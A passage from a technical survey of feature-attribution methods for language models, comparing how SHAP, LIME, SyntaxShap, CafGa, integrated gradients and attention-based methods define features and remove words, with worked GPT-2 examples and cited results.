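Switching the slots independently produces "Seattle, FL" and "Palm Coast, WA", as well as versions in which Sarah's sentence continues with "His". Five slots allow 32 versions of the prompt, and 24 of them contain at least one such mismatch. Shapley values average over all 32, so the score for "FL" partly measures the model's response to a place that doesn't exist.

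Grouping the city with the state and the name with the pronoun leaves three features and eight versions, all of them consistent. Grouping also handles words that carry the same information. If the program replaces only "Dave", the word "His" still indicates a man, so the name may seem unimportant. But each group gets only one score, so a user who wants separate scores for the name and the pronoun has to test the mismatched versions.

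Miglani and colleagues used sampled Shapley values to explain the output "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They report the five slots separately:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: "Dave" | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 |
| City: "Palm Coast" | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 |
| State: "FL" | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 |
| Occupation: "lawyer" | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 |
| Pronoun: "His" | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 |

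If the scores are on Captum's default scale, the log probability, "Palm Coast" multiplies the probability of "golf" by about 2.9 and that of "hiking" by about 0.42, on average, compared with the replacement cities. The figure for "hiking" applies after the model has written "playing golf,", because teacher forcing keeps the earlier output in place. A table like this needs a score for each output word. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* states that the library's LIME and Kernel SHAP return scores only for the whole output, so they would give only one column.

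Miglani and colleagues point to a possible gender bias, since "Dave" and "His" both have positive scores for golf and negative scores for cooking. This is weak evidence, because "Palm Coast" and "FL" show the same pattern. The published code also draws replacements from two pairs, "Sarah" with "Her" and "John" with "His". Drawing "John" changes the name but not the pronoun, so the scores mix the effect of gender with the effect of a particular name. A clearer test would use only women's names as replacements and group each name with its pronoun.

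A template can also produce unnatural text. The same code chooses the city and state separately, so it can produce "Seattle, MA", and one replacement occupation gives "is a engineer". The code also has "Palm Beach" where the table has "Palm Coast", so it may not be the exact code behind the table. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a later tutorial, draws the city and state as a pair and treats them as one feature. With only three features left, it can compute exact Shapley values.

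Neither the paper nor its code names the model. The tutorial repeats the example on a chat version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters according to the tutorial's text and 13 billion according to its code.

### Whole examples as features

A feature can be much longer than a city name. Miglani and colleagues also asked a model whether the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" was positive or negative, after showing it four labeled example reviews. They treated each example as one feature and removed it by leaving it out of the prompt.

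| Example | Label | Score for "Positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie was ok, the actors weren't great" | Negative | −0.041 |
| "I loved it, it was an amazing story!" | Positive | −0.275 |
| "Total waste of time!!" | Negative | −0.209 |
| "Won't recommend" | Negative | −0.040 |

All four examples lowered the score of the correct answer, and the only positive example lowered it most. The scores add up to −0.565, so, again assuming log probabilities, the examples together reduced the probability of "Positive" to about 57% of its value without them. Every example also lowered the correct answer's score in the tutorial's run on Llama 2.

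This doesn't show that the examples pushed the model towards "Negative", because the probability of "Positive" also falls if the model becomes more likely to start its answer with some other word. A contrast between "Positive" and "Negative" would distinguish the two cases.

The definition of the features may explain part of the result. The code adds the line "Here are some examples of movie reviews" whenever the prompt contains an example. The line has no score of its own, so its effect goes to whichever example comes first in each order. Averaged over the orders, each of the four examples receives a quarter of that effect. If the line alone lowered the log probability by 0.16, it would account for −0.04 of every score, and two of the examples would have almost no effect of their own. Making the line a fifth feature, included or removed independently of the examples, would test this.

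### Grouping by grammar

Users who don't have a template can use grammar as a guide instead. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) keeps tokens as features but uses grammar to restrict which groups of words the program tries together. It starts from a dependency tree, which attaches each word to the word it modifies or completes. In "I know many people who are Russian", "know" is at the top. "I" and "people" depend on "know", "many" and "are" depend on "people", and "who" and "Russian" depend on "are".

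The program works down the tree and can combine any words on one level, as long as it includes all the words on the levels above. A word's score is the average change in the next token's probability when the program adds the word to each permitted combination from its own level or higher. "Russian" has 9 such combinations of the other six words, instead of the 64 that a Shapley value requires. The only combination for "know" is the empty prompt, so its score is the effect it has alone.

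With this restriction, the scores needn't add up to the total effect. In the game where "hot" and "dog" together raise the target by 2, "hot" depends on "dog", so the program adds "dog" only to the empty prompt, where it scores 0. It adds "hot" both to the empty prompt and to "dog", for an average of 1. The two scores total 1, half of the real effect. SyntaxShap also doesn't solve the problem of word pieces, because it gives each piece its own place on the word's level of the tree, so "unic" and "orns" remain two features.

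Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with three sets of short English sentences. They kept the highest-scoring half of the words in each sentence and measured the total probability lost by the ten most likely next tokens, so lower figures are better. The SyntaxShap-W variant divides each word's score by the word's level in the tree.

| Method on GPT-2 | Negation | Generics | ROCStories |
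|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one token | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Random scores | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |

On GPT-2, both versions of SyntaxShap did much better than Partition SHAP and LIME, but worse than the simplest method on all three datasets. Removing one token and sampling Shapley values both worked better than SyntaxShap for finding the words that preserved GPT-2's prediction, though they may overlook the correlations between words, as Amara and colleagues object.

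On Mistral 7B, one of the two SyntaxShap versions had the best result on every dataset. Removing one token and sampled Shapley values, the two methods that worked best on GPT-2, both did worse than random scores on Mistral 7B. This result is strange, and conclusions about grammar are risky until someone explains it. SyntaxShap also handles only one English sentence at a time and depends on a correct parse.

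### Grouping by hand

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose the features. They start from words, sentences or paragraphs and mark the phrases they want to treat as one feature. The tool removes these features in different combinations, asks the model for ten answers to each altered text, and converts each answer to true or false with a rule such as "contains 'no'". Kernel SHAP then explains the proportion of true answers.

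In one example, GPT-4o mini must decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. With whole sentences as features, the two relevant sentences received high scores. The user then made separate features of phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", which also received high scores. A fidelity measure, based on how quickly the answer changes as the program removes or inserts the highest-scoring features, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

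Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. First, ten people with no experience of attribution used it to create explanations for five kinds of task, including question answering, restaurant reviews and prompts with faulty examples. Six of them had worked with machine learning. On a scale from 1 to 7, those six rated the tool 5.0 for ease of use, and the other four rated it 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, rating it 5.8 and 6.3 respectively.

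In the second stage, four machine learning specialists compared these explanations with automatic ones from MExGen and Partition SHAP. They saw ten sets of three explanations and chose the most helpful one in each. They preferred the human grouping 64% of the time, MExGen 28% and Partition SHAP 8%. They chose the human groupings most often (75%) on questions that required combining several facts. On the faulty prompts, the human groupings tied with Partition SHAP at 50% each.

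With four judges and ten sets, there were at most 40 choices, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The judges also rated how helpful an explanation seemed, which tests plausibility, and people may simply prefer phrases that another person chose. Boyle and colleagues include the fidelity measure partly to counter such bias, but they concede that it is somewhat circular because it removes text just as the explanation method does.

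### Is there a right set of features?

Captum's documentation says that what counts as an interpretable feature depends on the application and on what the user wants. For example, "Does it matter that Dave lives in Florida?" and "Does it matter that the prompt contains the letters FL?" are different questions that need different features, and both sets of Shapley values can be correct. Tokens are not necessarily the right features just because GPT-2 receives its input as tokens, since its response to "unicorns" may have little to do with its response to "unic".

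But the model's behaviour also makes some groupings better than others. Suppose a prompt mentions a hot dog in New York. The complete phrase "hot dog" raises the log odds of "mustard" by 2, the complete phrase "New York" raises them by another 2, and incomplete phrases do nothing. Two ways of forming two features give the same scores:

| Features | Score of each | Predicted effect of one feature alone | True effect |
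|---|---|---|---|
| "hot dog" and "New York" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "hot" + "New" and "dog" + "York" | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first grouping gives exact predictions for every altered prompt, while the second gives wrong ones whenever one feature is missing. At least for a given target and baseline, this difference is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on the user's preferences.

We can't choose the size of the features by fit alone, though. If the entire prompt is one feature, a linear surrogate has two coefficients and only two values to match, so it fits perfectly without showing which words mattered. Treating "Moscow" and "Kremlin" as one feature also gives an exact fit, but it hides that either word would have been enough. CafGa's rise in fidelity from 0.77 to 0.96 doesn't prove that the user found better boundaries either. Its fidelity measure counts the share of words removed, and smaller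 features let the program remove the decisive words without their neighbours.

Comparisons between groupings are fairer when the groupings have about the same number of features and are tested on altered prompts that weren't used to fit the surrogate. It is also better to choose the grouping before looking at the scores, because someone who keeps redrawing the boundaries until the explanation looks sensible may be fitting it to their own expectations instead of to GPT-2.

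## What it means to remove a word

GPT-2 has no mask token, so a program that removes a word has to replace it with something else or change the sequence that GPT-2 reads. The scores are always relative to that choice, as Mindful Modeler notes.

### One prompt, seven removals

The table shows seven methods applied to SHAP's prompt about Russians, with "Russian" removed in one column and the first four words removed in the next. The last column gives the position of "who", the fifth token in the original prompt, after those four words are removed.

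| Method | Without "Russian" | Without "I know many people" | Position of "who" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis, collapsed | I know many people who are .... | ... who are Russian. | 2 |
| Ellipsis, one per token | I know many people who are .... | ... ... ... ... who are Russian. | 5 |
| Deletion | I know many people who are. | who are Russian. | 1 |
| End-of-text token | I know many people who are [end]. | [end] [end] [end] [end] who are Russian. | 5 |
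| Hole in the attention mask | I know many people who are [hidden]. | [hidden ×4] who are Russian. | 5 |
| Zero vector | I know many people who are [zeros]. | [zeros ×4] who are Russian. | 5 |
| Fitting substitute | I know many people who are Italian. | She met several tourists who are Russian. | 5 |

An eighth row would average the target over several substitutes, such as "Italian", "German" and "Greek", with one run of GPT-2 for each.

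SHAP's text masker replaces removed tokens with the tokenizer's mask token if there is one and an ellipsis if not. With collapsing on, as in the unicorn notebook, one ellipsis replaces a run of removed tokens. GPT-2's training data contained plenty of ellipses, so "I know many people who are ..." isn't very strange input. But an ellipsis isn't neutral, because people use it to trail off or to mark an omission. This matters most at the end of a prompt. Whenever the last "a" of the unicorn prompt is missing, the text ends in an ellipsis, so the score of 4.799 for that "a" measures how much more likely "cave" is after "a" than after "...".

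Collapsing also discards a word's position in the prompt. GPT-2 receives "... a ..." whether the program keeps only the first "a" of the unicorn prompt or only the second, so its predictions are the same in both cases.

Deleting a word adds no new text to the prompt, but it puts words next to each other that were originally apart. Sometimes the result is grammatical English with a different meaning, as in "I know many people who are."

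The end-of-text token separated documents in GPT-2's training data. One web page rarely depends on the page before it, so GPT-2 has presumably learned to mostly ignore the text before this token. Replacing "Russian" with the token may therefore also cancel the effect of the words before "Russian", which would make "Russian" look too important.

Hiding a word's tokens with the attention mask leaves the text unchanged but stops other positions from using those tokens. This doesn't work for the last token of a prompt, because GPT-2 computes the next-token prediction from the vector at that position. Setting a token's embedding to zero, as Yin and Neubig did, works at any position, but no token in the vocabulary has an embedding of all zeros.

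### Shifted positions and the first token

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, with a different one for each of its 1,024 positions. When deletion moves "who" from position 5 to position 1, "who" gets a different position vector, and so does every word after it. Collapsed ellipses cause a smaller shift. The method credits the effect of these shifts to the removed words. Amara and colleagues call it a major challenge to separate this effect from the effect of the words themselves. Replacing each removed token with exactly one other token avoids the problem.

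Losing the first token may matter more than other shifts because of a phenomenon called an attention sink, in which a model directs a large share of its attention to the first position whatever the text is about. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in the smallest GPT-2. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave position 1 more than half of their attention on average. They then altered parts of the model to find the cause:

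| Change | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's vector set to zero, position vector kept | 56.1% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% |
| All position vectors removed | 9.9% |

The sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. In the first layer, a small network gives the vector for position 1 three extremely large numbers. In later layers, the weights that determine attention respond strongly to those numbers, so nearly every token attends to any vector that has them.

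If a program deletes the first word, the next word becomes the attention sink. That word also loses all its context, since GPT-2 passes information only forwards. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives this one-way flow as the reason the first token makes a natural anchor: every later token can attend to it, but attention never updates it with information from other tokens. In "who are Russian.", "who" is the sink, as "I" was in the full prompt.

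Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that models trained with a fixed start token lose the attention sink and perform much worse without that token. Models trained without a fixed start token form the sink at whichever token comes first, as GPT-2 does. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention, not predictions, so it isn't known how much changing the first token distorts attribution scores. A simple precaution is to begin every version of the prompt with the same unscored token, so that no scored word comes first.

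Hiding the first token with the attention mask can cause a different problem. If the other tokens keep their positions, none of them can attend to position 1, which never happened in GPT-2's training.

### The base value belongs to one text

In the theory behind SHAP, the base value is the model's average output. For GPT-2, the SHAP library instead uses the model's output on one particular text. Its text masker returns a single sample, with "no expectation averaging", according to the documentation.

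In the SHAP unicorn notebook, the fully masked text is a lone ellipsis, because SHAP collapses the 15 masked tokens into one. The base value of −12.574 for "cave" is the log odds that "cave" comes directly after "..." at the start of a text. It doesn't measure how common the word is, or how likely GPT-2 is to write it after a typical prompt. The 15 scores divide up the difference between this value and the log odds of "cave" after the full prompt, so they compare the prompt with a text that hardly anyone would type.

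Two baselines can also have nearly the same base value and still give different scores. In the vodka example, the base values for the ellipsis and the Italian prompt are −9.297 and −9.343, yet "Russian" scores 2.648 against the first and 2.43 against the second. Published scores should therefore include the text of the baseline as well as the base value.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Most masked prompts are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the text GPT-2 was trained on. If the model responds oddly to them, the scores may be a poor guide to how it handles the original prompt.

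Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the least important word from an input, then the next, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. In sentiment analysis, quiz questions and other tasks, the remaining words made no sense to people, who were less accurate with them than with the full input. They attribute this to models being overconfident and too sensitive to small changes, and they reduced the problem by training the models to be less certain about such inputs. With an overconfident model, a word that a human reader would need can score near zero because the model remains just as sure of its answer on nonsense.

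*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that people misread scores computed from text with words removed. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But if the data contained nothing like the altered text, the model's response depends partly on its random initial weights and on arbitrary training settings. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what people take them to convey. They also disagree with Hooker and colleagues, who had argued that one can't tell whether a model does worse because it lacks information or because the input is unusual. Hase and colleagues reply that this ambiguity doesn't arise for a single trained model, because only the input changed.

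One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Each word's score compares the model's output for that word with its output for the mask token, and the training data did not determine the output for the mask token.

The objection applies to some ways of removing a word from GPT-2 more than to others. GPT-2's training text included ellipses, so its response to them is at least partly learned, but that text included no zero vectors or hidden tokens. The objection is also stronger when more words are missing. "I know many people who are ..." could come from a real web page, but "... know ... who ..." almost certainly couldn't, and Shapley values give weight to both.

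Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming that a smaller fall means more familiar input. Hiding tokens in the attention mask and replacing them with the mask token worked best. Replacing them with zero vectors was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than using the mask token, and deleting them was up to 4.72 points worse than using the attention mask. Averaging over substitutes that BERT suggested did worst, regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

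These results are a weak guide for GPT-2 because BERT and RoBERTa, unlike GPT-2, learned to handle mask tokens in their original training. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how natural a text is. If a substitute turns "a good film" into "a dull film", the classifier should change its answer, which lowers its accuracy even though the new text is normal.

### Natural substitutes

Miglani and colleagues recommend using only replacements that leave the text natural. They warn that deleting tokens or inserting padding may take the input outside the natural range of text, where the model's outputs may not be accurate. But a natural substitute adds information of its own, so the score measures the effect of the original word relative to that substitute and varies with the substitute chosen.

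The full-prompt log odds in SHAP's vodka notebook show how much, if "Russian" is the only feature:

| Substitute for "Russian" | Score of "Russian" for "vodka" |
|---|---|
| Italian | 2.43 |
| German | 2.57 |
| Greek | 3.02 |
| Spanish | 3.33 |
| Indian | 4.25 |
| Australian | 4.28 |
| American | 4.41 |

A user who wants to know whether GPT-2 associates vodka with Russians more than with other Europeans needs different substitute words from a user who wants to compare Russians with Americans.

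Captum also accepts a distribution of substitutes, such as common first names in place of "Dave". The average score over the seven nationalities is 3.47. The average depends less on any single substitute, but the user still has to decide which nationalities to include and how to weight them. Including more European nationalities would lower the average. Averaging over seven substitutes also takes seven runs of GPT-2 instead of one.

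The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Averaging the log odds gives "Russian" a score of 3.47. Averaging the seven probabilities of "vodka" and then converting the result to log odds gives 3.19, because the average probability depends mostly on the nationalities that make "vodka" relatively likely. Averaging probabilities is the natural choice if the baseline represents not knowing the nationality, while averaging log odds gives the typical difference between two prompts.

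A program can also choose the substitutes. Amara and colleagues describe picking words whose vectors lie within some distance of the original word's vector to change the meaning slightly, or beyond some distance to change it a lot. In "My sister went to the park and saw a", the program might replace "park" with "school" or "basement". They acknowledge that the cut-off distance is subjective and consider the choice of replacement unresolved.

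### Training GPT-2 on gaps

The other remedy changes the model so that text with gaps is no longer unusual. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, did this with GPT-2. They begin from a definition of how a model ought to respond to a gap. Suppose it sees the first token of a text, $y_1$, but not the second, and has to predict the third. If $f$ is the model's prediction from complete text, the right answer is

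$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1)$$

Removing a word should mean averaging the model's predictions for the third token over every token $k$ that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely each $k$ is. With 50,257 possible tokens and several gaps, there are too many combinations to compute this average exactly.

GPT-2 is far from this ideal when it receives the gapped text directly. It makes reasonable predictions from the single word "the" at the first position, but when "the" appears alone at a later position, its top prediction is another "the". The missing attention sink may contribute to this failure, since nothing occupies position 1, but Vafa and colleagues didn't examine that. They corrected the failure by fine-tuning GPT-2 on texts with random words removed, which did not hurt its performance on complete text.

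Vafa and colleagues then used the fine-tuned model to find rationales, which are small sets of earlier words that are enough for GPT-2 to make the same top prediction (the target) as it does from the full text. Finding the smallest such set takes far too long for most texts, so they build one greedily. The program starts with no words and keeps adding whichever word most raises the target's probability until the target is the top prediction. In their illustration, the target is "bark" and the set already contains "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13 and adding "The" gives it 0.04, so the program adds "loud". In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge on Tuesday, the rationale for "constitutionality" included "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", but not "on Tuesday".

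The program starts with an empty text and adds words, so it handles interchangeable words differently than a method that deletes one word at a time. If either "Moscow" or "Kremlin" is enough for a prediction, the program adds one and stops. The rationale then contains a sufficient word, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the other had no influence.

In one test, Vafa and colleagues used prompts with a known answer to compare greedy rationales with sets built by adding words in the order given by gradients or attention weights. A typical prompt mentions a flight to Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and ends by asking for the capital.

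| Method | Average length in tokens | Rationales with no word from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.1 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% |
| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |

Nearly all the sets from every method contained the deciding word, such as "Japan". The greedy sets were much shorter than the others. In the 40 cases where Vafa and colleagues searched exhaustively for the shortest possible set, the greedy sets were about 1.2 times as long. But more than half of the greedy sets still contained a word from the irrelevant sentence.

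In another test, people chose the words that someone would need to guess the last word of a story passage. Over 107 passages, greedy rationales overlapped most with the human choices, scoring 0.35 out of 1 against 0.28 for the best alternative. But when each method could add only five words, attention averaged over all layers matched the human choices better. This suggests that the greedy method's advantage here comes largely from when it stops adding words.

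A drawback of this remedy is that the scores then describe a changed model. Vafa and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language shows why that matters. Each text consisted of 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and whichever digit was in the majority. They trained one model normally and another with random gaps. Both did equally well on complete texts, but when most of the digits were missing, only the model trained on gaps was suitably unsure of the answer. Two models can therefore agree on every normal input and still differ on the gapped inputs that SHAP and LIME use to compute their scores. Even if the fine-tuned model performs well, its explanation may not hold for the original GPT-2.

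Hase and colleagues used nearly the same remedy for classifiers, adding to each training batch a copy of its texts with most words removed. This improved accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the removal methods, while accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 52 points on average, but lowered the confidence of a model trained this way by only 36. Some of the 52-point drop probably came from the broken text rather than the loss of important words, though the comparison is between two different models.

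Training on text with gaps from the start is attractive to someone building a model, because they then explain the same model they use. Natural substitutes seem safer for studying the GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

### Should a substitute fit the remaining words?

Suppose a prompt contains "Anna" and "her", and a program removes "her" by replacing it. The program can choose a replacement that fits "Anna", which will nearly always be "her" again, or it can ignore "Anna", in which case the replacement will often be "his". Statisticians call the first kind of removal conditional and the second interventional or marginal.

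An invented example shows how much this matters. In the texts that supply the substitutes, "Anna" always comes with "her" and "John" with "his", and the two pairs are equally common. The target is 2 if the pronoun is "her" and 0 if it is "his", regardless of the name.

| Words kept | Target, substitutes that fit | Target, independent substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| "Anna" | 2 | 1 |
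| "her" | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of "Anna"** | **0.5** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of "her"** | **0.5** | **1** |

If the substitutes for removed words are chosen to fit the words that remain, "Anna" gets half the credit even though the model ignores names, because keeping "Anna" ensures that the pronoun is "her". "Her" gets all the credit if the substitutes are chosen independently of the remaining words.

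*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue for choosing substitutes independently of the words that stay. It treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. A user can change one input and leave the others alone, even if they usually occur together, so the paper argues that an input's effect should be measured that way. The substitutes can still fit each other. When both words are removed, the program can draw a complete pair such as "John" and "his".

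Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by filling in absent features conditionally on the present ones, and used independent substitutes only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional definition wrong and the independent substitutes correct, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example, measurements that the model did not use received scores, which is the same flaw as with "Anna" in the table.

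Critics reply that independent substitutes produce inputs that never occur. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) cites work by Aas and colleagues arguing that this can lead to incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. If a prompt contains both "Anna" and "his", for example, GPT-2 may fail to identify who is meant, which then affects the scores of both words. This is the out-of-distribution objection again, and it favours substitutes that fit the rest of the prompt, the kind Janzing and colleagues reject.

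Heskes and colleagues propose a third option, in which the user must state which features influence which. If the choice of name determines the pronoun, setting the name to "Anna" also changes the pronoun, and the effect of that change counts toward the name's score. In the example, "Anna" would again score 0.5, but the method would classify all of it as an indirect effect through the pronoun. This suits a user who wants to know what would happen if the story were about someone else.

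Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the question is which words GPT-2 relied on, because a method shouldn't give credit to a word that the model ignores. Conditional scores instead measure how much a word helps someone predict GPT-2's output without seeing the rest of the prompt. This difference is easy to miss when a language model fills the gaps, as RoBERTa does in ReAGent, because the substitutes fit the remaining words. Treating "Anna" and "her" as one feature, as with "Dave" and "His", avoids both the unnatural text and the misplaced credit.

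## Gradient and propagation methods on open weights

SHAP and LIME need only GPT-2's outputs, so they must rerun it for every altered prompt. With open weights, a program can also compute derivatives, which measure how fast the target changes as numbers inside the model change. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes them in one backward pass from the output to the input. In the smallest GPT-2, one pass yields 768 derivatives for each of the 15 tokens in the unicorn prompt, or 11,520 in total, and takes about as long as a few ordinary runs.

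A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, but most users want to know how the whole word affected the output.

### From derivatives to token scores

A token ID is only a label. There is a token 15496 but no token 15496.5, so the target has no derivative with respect to the ID. As Miglani and colleagues explain, gradient methods start instead from the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token, and then combine that vector's derivatives into one score. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $F$ is the target, the two simplest scores are

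$$\text{saliency}_i=\Big\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\Big\|_1,\qquad \text{gradient}\times\text{input}_i=e_i\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

Saliency adds up the absolute values of the token's 768 derivatives. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the target. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. The result estimates how far the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and is exact if the target is linear in the embedding. The same derivatives can also estimate the effect of replacing the token with any other. For example, multiplying them by the difference between the embeddings of "Russian" and "Italian" and adding up the products estimates the effect of that swap without running GPT-2 on the Italian prompt.

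These estimates can be badly wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the derivative at 2 is zero, so both scores are zero. Something similar can happen in GPT-2 when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, because the weight then hardly responds to small changes.

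Gradient scores also depend on whether the target is the output token's probability or its log odds. At a probability of $p$, the derivative of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of the log odds. If GPT-2 gives a token a probability of 0.99, that factor is 0.0099, so each prompt word's score is about 1% of its log-odds score. The ranking of the prompt words stays the same, but scores for different output tokens become hard to compare because the factor changes with each token's probability.

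### Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If $e$ stands for all the prompt's embeddings and $b$ for the baseline's, the score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i=(e_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(e-b)\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

The program moves all the embeddings together in a straight line from $b$ to $e$, in 20 to 300 steps. In the flat example, the average derivative between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

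The scores should add up to $F(e)-F(b)$, so a wrong total shows that the program took too few steps. Every smooth path between the same two points gives the same total, so a correct total doesn't justify choosing the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among single-path methods, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

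The path can change the scores even when every real input gives the same output. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, as in the "hot dog" game, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one all along the straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

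Integrated gradients evaluates the model at points between the baseline and input embeddings, which almost never match any token, unlike points between two drug doses, which are still real doses. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, suspected that Shapley values could produce artifacts by mixing parts of the input and the baseline in ways the model never saw in training. On text, integrated gradients is more open to this objection, because even a strange masked prompt consists of real tokens, whereas GPT-2 never received the midpoint between the embeddings of "unic" and an ellipsis.

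For integrated gradients on text models, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a baseline of zero embeddings. If the program leaves the position vectors in place, the base value for the unicorn prompt is GPT-2's prediction after 15 positions with no words in them. The paper also advises checking that the model's output is close to zero at the baseline. On GPT-2, this check rules out almost nothing if the output is a probability, because any particular next token is unlikely after nearly any text. For example, a single ellipsis passes when the target is "cave". If the baseline has one ellipsis per prompt token, both ends of the path from baseline to prompt are at least real text.

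Gradient SHAP uses a collection of baselines instead of one. For each sample, the program draws a baseline $b$ from the collection and a random point on the line from $b$ to the input, then averages over the samples:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\left[(e_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(e-b)\big)}{\partial e_i}\right]$$

With a single baseline, this average converges to integrated gradients. Despite the method's name, its scores therefore needn't be Shapley values.

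In the vodka example, with the prompts about the other seven nationalities as baselines, Gradient SHAP would give "Russian" the same average score as swapping the words. But swapping takes only eight runs of GPT-2, and Gradient SHAP would probably need many more samples. These methods save time when many tokens differ from the baseline, but then each token's score also depends on the path from the baseline to the prompt.

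### Attention weights

An attention weight in GPT-2 is only the proportion in which an attention step mixes vectors, although it looks like an attribution. It leaves out how large those vectors are and whether they raise or lower the target, and it is the same whether the user is explaining "cave" or "forest". In the later layers, the vector at the position of "unicorns" also contains information from earlier words, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word.

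The attention sink also inflates the weight of the first word. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jain and Wallace in which attention weights could often change without much effect on the prediction.

### ALTI-Logit and DePass

Each layer of GPT-2 adds its results to the vectors it receives. The final vector at the last position is therefore a sum, and apart from a rescaling step the logit of a token $w$ splits into the same parts:

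$$z_w=x^0\cdot U_w+\sum_l\Big(\sum_j a_j^l\cdot U_w+o^l\cdot U_w\Big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the starting vector at the last position, $a_j^l$ is what attention in layer $l$ adds from position $j$, $o^l$ is what that layer's feed-forward network adds, and $U_w$ is the vector that converts the sum into a logit for $w$.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum in a method called ALTI-Logit, which also estimates how much of each prompt token the vector at position $j$ contains. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

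They tested ALTI-Logit on differences between two logits, using three sizes of GPT-2 and several other small models. In one sentence given to the smallest GPT-2, the noun "report" determined whether "has" or "have" was correct. ALTI-Logit attributed the prediction to "report", while gradient norm, gradient × input and removing one token all failed to do so and disagreed with one another. On sets of similar sentences, ALTI-Logit consistently ranked the deciding word higher than those three methods did. Its estimate of the mixing helped most when that word was far from the prediction. As with Yin and Neubig's test, these results are evidence of faithfulness only if the model used the word that grammatically determines the answer.

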